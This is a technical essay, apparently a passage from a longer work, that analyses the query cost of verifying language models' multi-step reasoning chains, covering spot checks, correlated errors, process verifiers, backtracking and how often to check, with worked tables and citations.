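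Higher stakes can also change the best choice when reliability stays the same. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, give the example of an AI agent that stored a customer's address 60 days ago. The agent might reasonably use the address without checking to send routine documents, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable, and not send the item if it can't. For a single doubtful fact, they prove that as a mistake becomes more costly, the best choice moves from acting to checking to abstaining, though the checking stage disappears if checks cost too much. With a perfect verifier and a low enough checking cost, the best choice never moves from checking to abstaining. The same is true of certifying a chain, because neither *A* nor the average cost of certifying depends on *L*. Once the stakes are too high for trusting, one should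 certify if that costs less than *A* on average, and otherwise abstain.

They also stress that a check has no value unless its result could change the decision. In 640 simulated cases, they compared several ways of deciding whether an agent should go ahead with an action. Approving everything led to harmful approvals in 66.67% of cases. Checking everything reduced this to 23.67%, at an average cost of 1.976 per case. Their own method runs only the checks that could change the decision and abstains if the remaining risk is too high. It approved no harmful actions and cost 1.219 per case, but much of this safety came from abstaining, since it let the agent go ahead in only 44% of cases, compared with 63% when everything was checked.

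Another option is to check a single candidate and abstain if it fails. If *r* is known and candidates are independent and take no effort to generate, this never beats the better of certifying and abstaining immediately. After a failure, the chances and the work required are the same as before, so if the first candidate was worth checking, the next one is too.

Giving up after a failure makes more sense when generating candidates takes a lot of compute, because the first chain may already be there to check, while every further attempt requires a new one. Repeated failures can also lower the chance that the next candidate is true until checking is no longer worthwhile, even if it was at first. Suppose that *r* = 0.9 for half of all five-step questions, while for the other half the prior contains no true chain. The first candidate has a 30% chance of being true. The chance for the next candidate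 is 17% after one failure, 8% after two, and 4% after three.

### Checking only some of the steps

One way to do less checking is to pick *k* of the *c* steps at random and trust the chain if the verifier accepts all of them. If the chain contains a single false step, a spot check misses it with probability 1 − *k*/*c*. In the Pushkin chain, where only his age is wrong, checking two of the three steps would miss the mistake one time in three. Checking 5 steps out of 20 misses a single false step 75% of the time, and reducing this to 5% takes 19 checks. Spot checks work better when a bad chain has many false steps. If 5 of the 20 steps are false, 5 checks miss them all only 19% of the time.

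Failures on long tasks may typically come from a single mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examines agents on long tasks in three domains and concludes that they fail mainly because one early mistake goes unnoticed and uncorrected, rather than because they make more mistakes than on short tasks.

One might still hope that spot checks are a good compromise when full certification is expensive. Suppose someone checks *k* steps of each candidate, drops any candidate that fails and trusts the first one that passes. If steps are true or false independently, the unchecked steps are all true with probability *r*^(*c* − *k*), so the average total cost is

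*v*(1 − *r^k*)/((1 − *r*)*r^k*) + *L*(1 − *r*^(*c* − *k*)).

For *c* = 5 and *r* = 0.9, in units of *v*, this gives:

| Cost of a wrong answer | No steps checked | Two steps checked | All five steps checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| 30 | 12.3 | 10.5 | 6.9 |

Checking two steps never gives the lowest total cost here, because the total is a fixed amount plus a multiple of 1/*r^k*. As *k* increases, the total rises throughout if *L*/*v* is below the earlier break-even point, 1/((1 − *r*)*r^c*), and falls throughout if *L*/*v* is above it. When all steps are equally reliable and take the same effort to check, it is therefore best to check all of them or none. Partial checking can be better if some steps are more doubtful than others, or if the verifier does not have time for the whole chain.

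Spot checks are also a good way to estimate *r*, which the break-even rule requires. If a verifier checks one random step in each of 100 chains and accepts 90 of those steps, *r* is about 0.9, give or take 0.06. For five-step chains, that is precise enough to decide between trusting and certifying unless the loss from a wrong answer is equivalent to between about 15 and 31 queries.

Checking steps at random is wasteful if someone else can point to the mistake. In one of the debate protocols in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one AI system writes out a whole computation, an opponent names the step it considers wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. The number of queries therefore does not grow with the length of the computation, provided that the opponent can find the mistake.

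## What if the prior's errors are not independent?

The estimates so far assume that the steps in a chain fail independently, that each new candidate is an independent draw, and that *r* is the same for every question. Language models violate all three assumptions. Depending on how they do so, certifying an answer can take fewer queries than the formulas predict, many times more, or an unlimited number.

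### Mistakes within one chain

Blum and colleagues derive *r^c*, the chance that a whole chain is true, from the reliability of its edges. This does not follow if *r* describes each edge on its own. Suppose the prior contains two chains from Pushkin to Colorado:

- Pushkin – 38 – Colorado, where only the first step is false.
- Pushkin – 37 – Colorado, where only the second step is false.

If the prior suggests each chain half the time, each step is true with probability 1/2. But every candidate contains exactly one false step, so the procedure never certifies anything. The formulas predict instead that a quarter of candidates are true and that finding one takes six queries on average. A model could produce such a pair of chains by naming Colorado first and then writing steps to fit.

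The chance that at least one of *c* steps is false can be as high as the sum of their separate chances, *c*(1 − *r*). The reliability of each step therefore guarantees only that a chain is true with probability at least 1 − *c*(1 − *r*), or zero if that is negative. At *r* = 0.9, this bound is 0.5 for five steps and zero for ten. For example, if every ten-step chain has exactly one false step, in a random position, each step is 90% reliable but no chain is entirely true. At the other extreme, if all the mistakes fall in the same chains, 90% of chains are entirely true, however long they are.

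The table shows how much this matters at *r* = 0.9, with checking that stops at the first failure.

| How the mistakes fall | Five-step chains that are true | Average queries | Ten-step chains that are true | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never two in one chain | 50% | 8.0 | 0% | no limit |
| Independently | 59% | 6.9 | 35% | 18.7 |
| All steps false together | 90% | 5.1 | 90% | 10.1 |

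The argument works if we assume instead that each step is true with probability at least *r* given that all the steps before it are true. The chance that the whole chain is true is then at least *r^c*, as before. The Pushkin pair violates this assumption, because the second step is always false when the first is true.

Under the same assumption, the exact formula for stopping at the first failure becomes an upper limit. Let *r_i* be the probability that step *i* is true when the earlier steps are. The average number of queries is the sum, over all steps *i*, of 1/(*r_i* × *r*_(*i*+1) × … × *r_c*). If no *r_i* is below *r*, no term exceeds the corresponding power of 1/*r*, and those powers add up to the earlier formula. This still requires the candidates to be independent, but not the steps.

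Mistakes that tend to occur together don't make an error-free answer less likely than independent mistakes would. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives this result for chains of AI agents. If errors are positively associated, roughly meaning that one makes others more likely, the chance of a chain without errors is at least the product of the separate reliabilities. The chance can fall below that product when mistakes tend to exclude one another.

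### What happens in long chains

In the largest recent comparison, long chains succeeded more often than the product of their subtasks' success rates predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on tasks that involve calls to simulated web services. The models attempted each subtask alone and in chains of up to 20. For chains of two, the product matched the observed success rate of about 84%. For chains of 20, the product was 41.4%, but the models completed 74.4%. That is the rate to expect if each subtask were independently 98.5% reliable instead of 95.7%, which would reduce the average number of candidates needed from 2.4 to 1.3.

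Part of the gap comes from the grading. A chain passes if its final result and any earlier results that later subtasks depend on are right, so some passing chains may contain mistakes that a step-by-step verifier would reject. The other likely reason is that successes are correlated, since a model that handles the early subtasks in a simulated environment tends to handle the later ones. Wan and colleagues do not measure how much each contributes. Their comparison also excludes two groups of tasks that no model completed at this length, and including them lowers the observed rate to 60.9%.

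*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It describes runs as tending either to go well or to derail completely.

Reliability can also change over the course of a chain. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that required no knowledge or planning. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time, but by turn 15 even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If reliability were constant, it would have to be about 95.5% per turn to produce that result.

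To find the cause, they replaced the models' earlier answers with a history with a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history was fully correct, and it fell further as they added errors. Larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect after a correct history but did worse when the history contained errors. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong.

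The harm that errors do to later steps matters less for certification than one might expect, because a chain already fails at its first false step. Certification depends instead on how reliable each step is when all earlier steps are correct. Averaging over all steps, including those that follow a mistake, would underestimate this reliability for models that are more likely to make a mistake after an earlier one.

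The search needs more candidates if reliability declines at later steps even when all earlier steps are correct. If it falls steadily from 0.99 at the first step to 0.95 at the hundredth, only about 5% of 100-step chains are true, compared with 37% if it stays at 0.99. The search then needs 21 candidates on average instead of 2.7. An unreliable step also adds more queries when it comes late in the chain. If one step of a two-step chain is always true and the other is true half the time, certifying the chain takes three queries on average when the doubtful step comes first and four when it comes last.

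These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best systems were already much more reliable when they could reason at length. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one response with at least 80% accuracy, or about 99.99% per step. Claude 4 Sonnet came second with 432 numbers.

Longer tasks were still harder for models in measurements from 2026. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D simulations in which one physical event has to cause the next. GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 stages was roughly one-fifth of its score on short sequences, though its score fell much less when it used the coding tool Codex CLI. The benchmark scores whole simulations, so it does not measure how reliable each step is.

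Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured individual steps on a small model, Qwen3-8B, with thinking off. In each of 20 runs, the model kept a ledger for 400 steps, counting the records, adding two numbers and saying whether a record had appeared before. It never miscounted in the 8,000 steps. But it made a mistake about repeated records in 7 of the 20 runs during the first 200 steps, and in 12 of the other 13 during the next 200. At the earlier error rate, it would have made such a mistake in only about four of those 13. The work had become harder because some of the later records repeated ones from 150 or 300 steps before.

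A single *r* is therefore at best an average over step types and positions. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's error rate differed between states even within one kind of calculation.

The position of mistakes also affects how many queries it takes to reject a chain. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that the median failure began 18% of the way through the run. They used Claude to read and label the runs, so the exact figure depends on its labels. If false steps in candidate chains come equally early, a verifier that checks steps in order will reject most bad chains after a few queries.

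### Candidates that share a mistake

Suppose the prior's only age at death for Pushkin is 38, which is wrong. The model can still write hundreds of chains by varying the states and flowers, but they all fail at the first step. The procedure never stops because the model can always write another chain.

Recording the verifier's answers saves queries but doesn't add 37 to the answers the prior can suggest. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that when no candidate is correct, better judging cannot help, and the candidates have to be generated differently. A lack of correct candidates caused most of the remaining failures in its main experiment, which used SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems.

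If the prior contains no true chain for even a small share of questions, the average number of candidates per search is infinite unless somebody sets a limit. Suppose *r* is 0.9 for 90% of five-step questions, and the prior contains no true chain for the other 10%. With a limit of 100 candidates, the average search uses 11.5, and 10 of those come from the questions with no true chain. A limit of six reduces the average to 2.1, and the search still succeeds for 99.5% of the questions that have a true chain.

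Models often repeat the same mistake. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on many versions of the same arithmetic word problems with different numbers. Failures clustered on particular numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. In *MortarBench* (2026), a test about mortgage applications, each question came with two different sets of documents. GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely to fail on the second set if it had failed on the first. Across models, this ratio ranged from 3.0 to 10.7, whereas independent errors would give 1.

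Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. He sampled eight answers per problem from several models, including Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off. The table shows the results for that model.

| Test | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 30% | 49% |
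| AIME (competition mathematics) | 10% | 19% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 16% | 59% |
| GPQA Diamond (science, four options) | 61% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects, ten options) | 59% | 77% |

On GPQA Diamond, two answers picked at random from the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. Match rates are much lower on AIME than on the multiple-choice tests, partly because a model can write any number as its answer. A smaller Qwen3 model also made more repeated errors when thinking was on.

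Thinking still helped overall. With it, the share of problems that the model got wrong in more than half its samples fell from 37% to 14%, averaged over both Qwen3 sizes and all five tests. There would therefore be fewer hard questions to verify, but on those that remained, a second attempt would be more likely to repeat the first mistake.

These figures are only indirect evidence about steps, because they concern final answers. Two chains can reach the same wrong answer through different false steps, as the two Colorado chains do. Models also don't always repeat the same type of error. In *NovelAPIBench* (2026), a test of writing code with unfamiliar software, 38–53% of the tasks with at least one failure in five attempts had more than one type of failure. Shuffling the failures between tasks would have raised this to 61–80%, so failures on the same task do tend to be of the same type.

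### Fresh and varied candidates

A candidate that a model writes in the same conversation as a rejected one is not independent of it. The rejected chain is still in the model's context, and the experiments with false histories suggest that this can cause further errors. Starting each candidate in a new conversation avoids the problem. Sinha and colleagues found that removing older turns from the context kept a model reliable for longer, while asking models to recheck their earlier answers gave mixed results. But their histories did not mark the errors as errors. A model that learns from the verifier that 38 is false may do better than one that starts afresh, if it uses the correction.

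Separate conversations do not remove mistakes that come from the model's training. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) distinguishes random error from shared error in a study of rough numerical estimates. Once the average error for each question was subtracted, the correlations between estimates from the same model were close to zero (−0.010 to 0.032), so the samples were nearly independent for a given question. But their average was wrong, and different models tended to err on the same questions in the same direction.

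Changing how a model generates candidates sometimes helps. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) examined tasks where the most common plan among a model's samples was wrong. For Qwen3.5-9B, the same wrong plan was again the most common in 24 of 25 cases when the model was run a second time, and in 14 of 15 cases with a different generation procedure. For GPT-4o mini, the same wrong plan was the most common in only 5 of 22 cases with the different procedure.

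Using different models makes the errors more varied. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer on only 6 of 198 science questions and none of 530 mathematics problems. On one of the six, all four models chose the same unit, giving the energy of a reaction per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram.

A single model can be consistently wrong on many questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed samples collected by 53 students, who wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question. On 28% of the GPQA Diamond questions they tried with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, every student who ran the question found that at least 80% of the samples agreed on a wrong answer. Some of the answer keys may be wrong, and part of the agreement came from a preference for certain option positions.

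Models from different companies still share some errors. Of the 14 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong in Ding's smaller comparison, they chose the same wrong option on 10, compared with about five expected by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often, so switching between strong models may help less than switching between weak ones.

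Choosing models carefully can make the candidates more varied. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the outputs of 38 models and chose groups of five that seemed to produce text in different ways. Under majority voting, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than groups of similar ability. Variety could help more with a verifier, because one correct candidate out of five is enough, but the study covers only voting.

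### Questions of unequal difficulty

Even if candidates for each question are independent, the average number needed depends on how reliability varies between questions. Suppose candidates are true 90% of the time for half the questions and 1% of the time for the other half. The easy questions need 1.1 candidates on average and the hard ones need 100, so the average over all questions is about 51. Putting the average reliability, 45.5%, into the formula would give only 2.2.

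Averaging the step reliability *r* does not solve the problem. With five-step chains, these survival rates correspond to *r* = 0.98 and *r* = 0.40. Their average, 0.69, gives an estimate of about 6.5 candidates, which is still far too low. Averaging underestimates the number of candidates needed because that number grows steeply as reliability falls.

The same mixture shows what a limit on the number of candidates does.

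| Limit on candidates | Questions certified | Certified according to the average | Average candidates used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 46% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 52% | 95% | 3.0 |
| 20 | 59% | over 99.9% | 9.7 |
| 100 | 82% | over 99.9% | 32.3 |
| none | 100% | 100% | 50.6 |

Repeated attempts at the same questions can reveal whether errors are independent, which a test with one candidate per question cannot. In the web-service tasks of Wan and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in 88.4% of its attempts. If every attempt at every task independently had that chance of success, five attempts would all fail on about one task in 48,000. They all failed on 7.7% of the 467 tasks, or about 36. Half of these may be special cases. All 19 models failed on 18 tasks, possibly because the instructions left out something that the grader checked.

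Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied the spread in more detail in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They had Pythia models, now several generations old, repeatedly attempt 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that all *k* attempts fail shrank exponentially with *k*, as the formula for independent attempts predicts. Averaged over the problems, however, the failure rate fell only as a power of *k*, because a few very hard problems remained unsolved after many attempts.

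Let *p* be the chance that an attempt at a problem succeeds. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of problems near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1), the share still unsolved after *k* attempts falls in proportion to 1/*k^b*. With *b* = 1/2, for example, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts.

In generate-then-verify, a question with survival probability *p* needs 1/*p* candidates on average. This number is finite for each question, but when *b* is 1 or less, hard questions are common enough to make its average over all questions infinite.

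The simplest case is *b* = 1, with survival probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Candidates are true half the time on average, but without a limit, the average number of candidates needed to certify a question is infinite. With a limit of *m* candidates per question, 1/(*m* + 1) of the questions remain uncertified, and the average number of candidates used is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*. A limit of 100 therefore certifies 99% of questions with 5.2 candidates on average.

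The even spread also gives a rule for when to stop. After *k* failures, the chance that the next candidate is true is 1/(*k* + 2), which is 1/2 at first, 1/11 after nine failures and 1/101 after 99. Suppose giving up is as bad as making 100 queries, and each candidate takes four queries to check. Another candidate is worth checking only while its chance of being true is above 4%, so the search should stop after 23 failures.

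Choosing a limit for a real system requires knowing how many very hard questions there are. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore recommends using most test samples on the hardest problems. Whether a model succeeds 25% or 75% of the time on a problem barely affects the results of many attempts, since repeated sampling soon solves the problem in either case. Success rates of 1%, 0.01% and zero lead to very different results, but telling them apart takes hundreds or thousands of samples.

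## Does checking each step before generating the next one cost less?

Checking during generation usually takes much less work, because a false step then wastes one proposal instead of a whole chain. The model proposes a single step, and the verifier accepts or rejects it. The model then proposes the next step if this one was accepted, or a replacement for this step alone if it was rejected.

For the Pushkin question, the queries could go like this:

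1. Pushkin – 38? No.
2. Pushkin – 37? Yes.
3. 37 – Nevada? No.
4. 37 – Nebraska? Yes.
5. Nebraska – goldenrod? Yes.

Checking whole candidates took six queries, or five with a list of the verifier's earlier answers. The list saves queries only when a later candidate happens to repeat steps the verifier has already judged, whereas when each step is checked before the next is generated, every new proposal builds on the steps already accepted.

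If each proposal is true with probability *r*, a step takes 1/*r* queries on average, so a chain of *c* steps takes *c*/*r*. At *r* = 0.9 and *c* = 20, that is 22 queries, compared with 72 when the procedure generates whole candidates and drops each one at its first failure. The earlier formula for whole candidates equals the sum 1/*r* + 1/*r*² + … + 1/*r^c*. Checking step by step replaces every term with the smallest one, 1/*r*.

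| Step reliability (*r*) | Chain length (*c*) | Average queries, whole candidates | Average queries, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 72.3 | 22.2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 62.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 173 | 101 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 2.3 million | 1,010 |

The saving is small when most candidates are true and very large when few are. It is also large when one step is much harder than the rest. Suppose 19 steps have a reliability of 0.9 and the last one has a reliability of 0.01. Checking each step before generating the next takes about 121 queries on average, 100 of them on the last step. Generating whole candidates takes about 6,500, because every failure at the last step restarts the search from the first step.

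The model also generates fewer steps, an average of 22 instead of 164.5 when *r* = 0.9 and *c* = 20. If generating a step costs *g* and checking it costs *v*, as before, the average total cost is (*g* + *v*)*c*/*r*.

Because certification now takes fewer queries, it is worthwhile at smaller losses. Ignoring the cost of generation, certifying is better than trusting the first chain when *L*/*v* > *c*/(*r*(1 − *r^c*)), where *L* is the loss from a wrong answer. For 20 steps, the break-even loss falls from 82 queries to 25 at *r* = 0.9, and from 2.1 million to 40 at *r* = 0.5. At *r* = 0.99, it falls only from 122 to 111.

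Step-by-step checking can take longer, however, because the model has to wait for each answer before it continues. Suppose a panel of experts takes a day to answer a set of questions of any size. A 20-step chain at *r* = 0.9 then takes about 22 days. If the panel checks whole chains instead, the model can write 36 of them in advance, which gives a 99% chance that at least one is true, and the panel can check all 720 steps in one day.

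The formula *c*/*r* also assumes that new proposals for a step are independent and that the model can suggest a true one. If the model only ever suggests 38 for Pushkin's age, which is wrong, no proposal passes the first check. The same problem arises when checking whole candidates.

### Verifiers for unfinished text

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses this kind of checking for language models, which write text one token at a time. Its process verifier takes an unfinished text and returns yes if the text can be completed in a way that meets the requirements, for example that every bracket has a partner.

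In the paper's simplest example, the only acceptable output is a string of *c* zeros, and the generator chooses each digit, 0 or 1, with equal probability. Rejection sampling generates complete strings until one is right. This takes 2^*c* strings on average, or *c* × 2^*c* generator calls. Tokenwise rejection sampling checks each digit with the process verifier and redraws it if rejected, which takes 2*c* generator calls on average. For 20 digits, the averages are about 21 million calls and 40 calls, respectively.

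These are the formulas *c*/*r^c* and *c*/*r* with *r* = 1/2, but Botta and colleagues count only calls to the generator, not queries to the verifier. Rejection sampling queries the verifier only once per string, or about a million times for 20 digits. Tokenwise sampling queries it after every generator call, so 20 digits take 40 generator calls and 40 verifier queries.

They also prove that generation can be very hard without a process verifier. In their example, a generator writes strings of *c* binary digits and chooses all but the last at random. It normally picks the last digit so that the number of ones is odd, but after one secret sequence of *c* − 1 digits, it makes the number even. The task is to output a string with an even number of ones that this generator could have written. Only one exists, and a wrong guess reveals only that it was wrong. Their theorem gives a lower bound of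 2^(*c* − 1) generator calls on average for any method, which is 524,288 for 20 digits. Trying the sequences in random order would in fact take about half as many on average, but the growth is exponential either way.

The evidence for an exponential saving from a process verifier comes from the string of zeros, not from this lower bound. In the lower bound's example, a process verifier would accept every unfinished string, because more digits can always make the string even and the verifier by definition checks only the requirement, not what the generator can write. Tokenwise sampling would then almost certainly get stuck at the last digit, where the generator would produce the same wrong digit again and again.

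Another of their examples shows that a process verifier may be very hard to build. The task is to choose items whose weights add up to an exact total. Adding up the weights is enough to check a finished selection, but finding a correct one is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on all large cases. A process verifier for this task would have to solve that hard problem, because its answer about an empty selection would reveal whether any solution exists.

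### Going back more than one token

In their experiments, Botta and colleagues used trained verifiers, which make mistakes, and a procedure that can backtrack. When the verifier rejects the text so far, the procedure erases the last few tokens instead of only the last one. The model rewrites them by choosing its most probable token each time, then returns to normal sampling. This tends to lead back to more typical text, which helps because unusual passages were a cause of the model's mistakes. The procedure can backtrack only a set number of times.

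The first test of backtracking used a small model trained to write balanced brackets. On 10,000 new prompts with an unusual mix of brackets, backtracking up to four times, by four tokens each time, reduced the number of wrong completions from 462 to 200. When the model already avoided improbable tokens, the reduction was smaller, from 240 to 179.

In the more realistic test, CodeLlama, a 2023 code-writing model, wrote test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. With backtracking, the number of distinct correct test cases was 71.4% of the number requested. Ordinary sampling at its best settings reached 66.0%, and writing two versions of each line and keeping the better one reached 68.4%. The standard errors are 1.1, 4.2 and 3.8 percentage points respectively, so these differences could be due to chance. Backtracking's advantage was much clearer when the model sampled more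 randomly, at 44.0% against 26.9%.

A hand-written, rule-based verifier that was always correct raised the best result only to 71.9%. This suggests that the generator caused most of the remaining failures.

### True steps that lead nowhere

A process verifier accepts a step only if the chain can still succeed, whereas a verifier of single facts, like the one in the graph model, checks only whether the step is true. Suppose the task is to connect Alice with Italian food, and the model proposes "Alice likes sushi". The verifier of single facts accepts this step because it is true. But if no true edge joins sushi to Italian food, the verifier will reject every proposal for the last step, and the procedure can never finish as long as it keeps the accepted step.

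Whole candidates avoid this problem because each is a complete path from *s* to *t* in the prior, so it reaches the goal if all its steps are true. A chain built forwards from *s* may not reach *t* even when every step is true.

Let *u* be the probability that a true step leads towards the goal, given that all earlier steps did. The other true steps lead into dead ends. If the procedure detects a dead end only after building all *c* steps and then starts again, it needs on average 1/*u^c* chains of *c*/*r* queries each, or *c*/(*ru^c*) queries in total, which is again exponential in *c*. If a process verifier rejects each step into a dead end immediately, the total is *c*/(*ru*).

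The table gives the average number of queries for 20 steps at *r* = 0.9. The middle column assumes that each dead end becomes apparent after five more steps and that the procedure then returns to exactly the right place.

| Share of true steps that lead on (*u*) | Noticed at once | Noticed after five more steps | Noticed at the end, then restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 25 | 37 | 183 |
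| 0.8 | 28 | 56 | 1,930 |
| 0.5 | 44 | 156 | 23 million |

Even at *u* = 0.9, restarting takes more queries than the 72 for whole candidates. Most of the increase comes from throwing away good steps along with bad ones, since a search that notices dead ends late but goes back to the right fork still takes relatively few queries.

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, prove a related result for graphs in which every edge is true. In their graphs, a short route and one twice as long connect each junction to the next, and nothing at the junction shows which is which. The task is to find out which of two possible goals is connected to the start. One search with a budget slightly above twice the length of the shortest path almost always succeeds. With a budget clearly below 1.5 times that length, a search does hardly better than guessing, and the number of such searches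 a majority vote needs grows exponentially with the number of junctions.

This is because a short search has to happen to choose the shorter route at most junctions. Suppose a search never turns back and chooses between the two routes at random. To finish within 1.2 times the shortest path, it can take the long route at no more than a fifth of the junctions. The chance of this is about 1 in 170 with 20 junctions and 1 in 11,000 with 40. Although wrong turns in this theorem lead to detours rather than dead ends, continuing one search is still much better than repeatedly starting new ones.

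A proof step that Lean accepts can still lead to a dead end. *Nazrin* (2026), which describes a tool for automatic proofs in Lean, gives the example of proving that some natural number *x* satisfies *x* − 2 = 0. Lean accepts any natural number as *x*, but choosing 5 leaves the goal 5 − 2 = 0, which can't be proved. Lean guarantees that proving all the remaining goals proves the original one, but not that a provable goal leaves only provable goals behind. *Beyond Theorem Proving* (2025) explains that these are separate properties.

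Language models do take true but unhelpful steps. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) found that when InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, got a proof wrong, its first departure from the expected proof was far more often a valid but misleading step than an invalid one. Many of its correct proofs also contained misleading steps, so it sometimes recovered from them. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) found that accuracy still collapsed beyond a certain complexity when models had to plan a proof with several branches. Today's models are much stronger than those in either study, so their *u* could be considerably higher.

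### Estimating whether a chain can still succeed

Developers usually approximate a process verifier with a process reward model, which is trained to score unfinished chains. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some of these models judge whether each step is correct, while others estimate the probability that the chain will end in a correct answer. Only the second kind can identify a chain that is unlikely to reach a correct answer even though every step so far is correct.

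*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes a common way to obtain training data for such estimates, which is to have a model complete the same unfinished chain several times and count how often it reaches the right answer. During a search, judging the first step of a 20-step chain this way with eight continuations would mean generating up to 152 more steps, nearly as many as the 164.5 needed when generating whole candidates at *r* = 0.9. A trained model can make the same judgement without generating the continuations.

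*SCAN* (2025) points out that the estimates measure how likely the model writing the continuations is to reach the answer, which can be a very poor guide to whether the current step is correct. *SCAN* labels a step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds. If the model succeeds from a correct step 10% of the time, all eight continuations fail 43% of the time, and *SCAN* labels the step incorrect.

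Another option is to ask a language model directly, as *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) does with a prompt to classify the current goals as provable, unprovable or uncertain. The instructions include a warning that "difficult" does not mean "unprovable" and restrict "unprovable" to cases where the model is confident. This caution makes sense because abandoning a good branch can lose the only route to a proof.

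When a search finds a dead end, it needs a way to choose how far to go back. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), a model makes this choice for AI agents in two stages. It first picks a range of saved states from before the decision that set the agent on the failing course, then chooses one state from that range, excluding those already known to lead to dead ends. The model is also given the number of times the agent has returned to each state, which can help it avoid returning to the same one repeatedly. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) uses random backtracking to limit the damage from a process verifier's own errors.

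### What feedback is worth

Zhao and colleagues calculate the cost of checking when each step has one right result and the steps have a fixed order, so there are no dead ends. With a perfect check after every step, the average cost is *c*(1 + *w*)/*r*, where *w* is again the cost of a check and the unit is the cost of generating one step. They also extend the formula to verifiers that make mistakes.

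Without a verifier, a system can repeat each step several times and take a vote. Suppose the model gives the right result 90% of the time and the same wrong result the other 10%. For a 99% chance that all 20 steps of a chain are right, a simple majority vote needs 11 attempts per step. For 2,000 steps it needs 19, because each vote must be more reliable when there are more that could go wrong. With a perfect verifier, both chains need an average of 1.1 attempts per step.

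Zhao and colleagues prove that this penalty is unavoidable in some cases. In those cases, the number of calls must grow in proportion to *c* log(*c*/δ)/γ², where γ is the gap between the probability of the right result and that of the most likely wrong one, and δ is the acceptable chance that the chain fails. Their proof uses a tree of choices in which the model behaves the same after a wrong turn as after a right one, so nothing later reveals the mistake. The proof applies to methods that get no feedback and cannot revise earlier steps. If γ and the work per check are fixed, a perfect verifier removes the logarithmic factor.

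A logarithm grows slowly, so the penalty can be manageable even for very long chains. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It asked GPT-4.1 mini for one move per call and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. Conditions were favourable, though, because the prompt explained the strategy and the errors were close to independent. In two runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model got no move wrong in both.

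### How often to check

Some verifiers can judge several steps at once for a fixed price. Checking after every step is then wasteful, but waiting until the end means redoing the whole chain after any mistake. If the verifier checks after every *k* steps and the model redoes a rejected segment, the average cost is

(*c*/*k*) × (*k* + *w*)/*r^k*.

There are *c*/*k* segments. Each attempt at a segment costs *k* + *w*, and each segment takes 1/*r^k* attempts on average. Setting *k* = 1 gives the cost of checking every step, and *k* = *c* gives the cost of generating whole candidates and checking each one once at the end.

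Zhao and colleagues derive the best interval from this formula. If β = −ln *r*, the cost is lowest when *k*² + *wk* = *w*/β, so

*k* = (√(*w*² + 4*w*/β) − *w*)/2.

With an error rate of 0.049 and a check that costs as much as one generated step, β is 0.0502. The square root is then √(1 + 79.6) ≈ 8.98, and *k* is 3.99, or about four steps. For a chain of 16 steps, the costs are:

| Steps between checks (*k*) | Chance that a segment passes | Average cost |
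|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34 |
| 2 | 90% | 27 |
| 4 | 82% | 24 |
| 8 | 67% | 27 |
| 16 | 45% | 38 |

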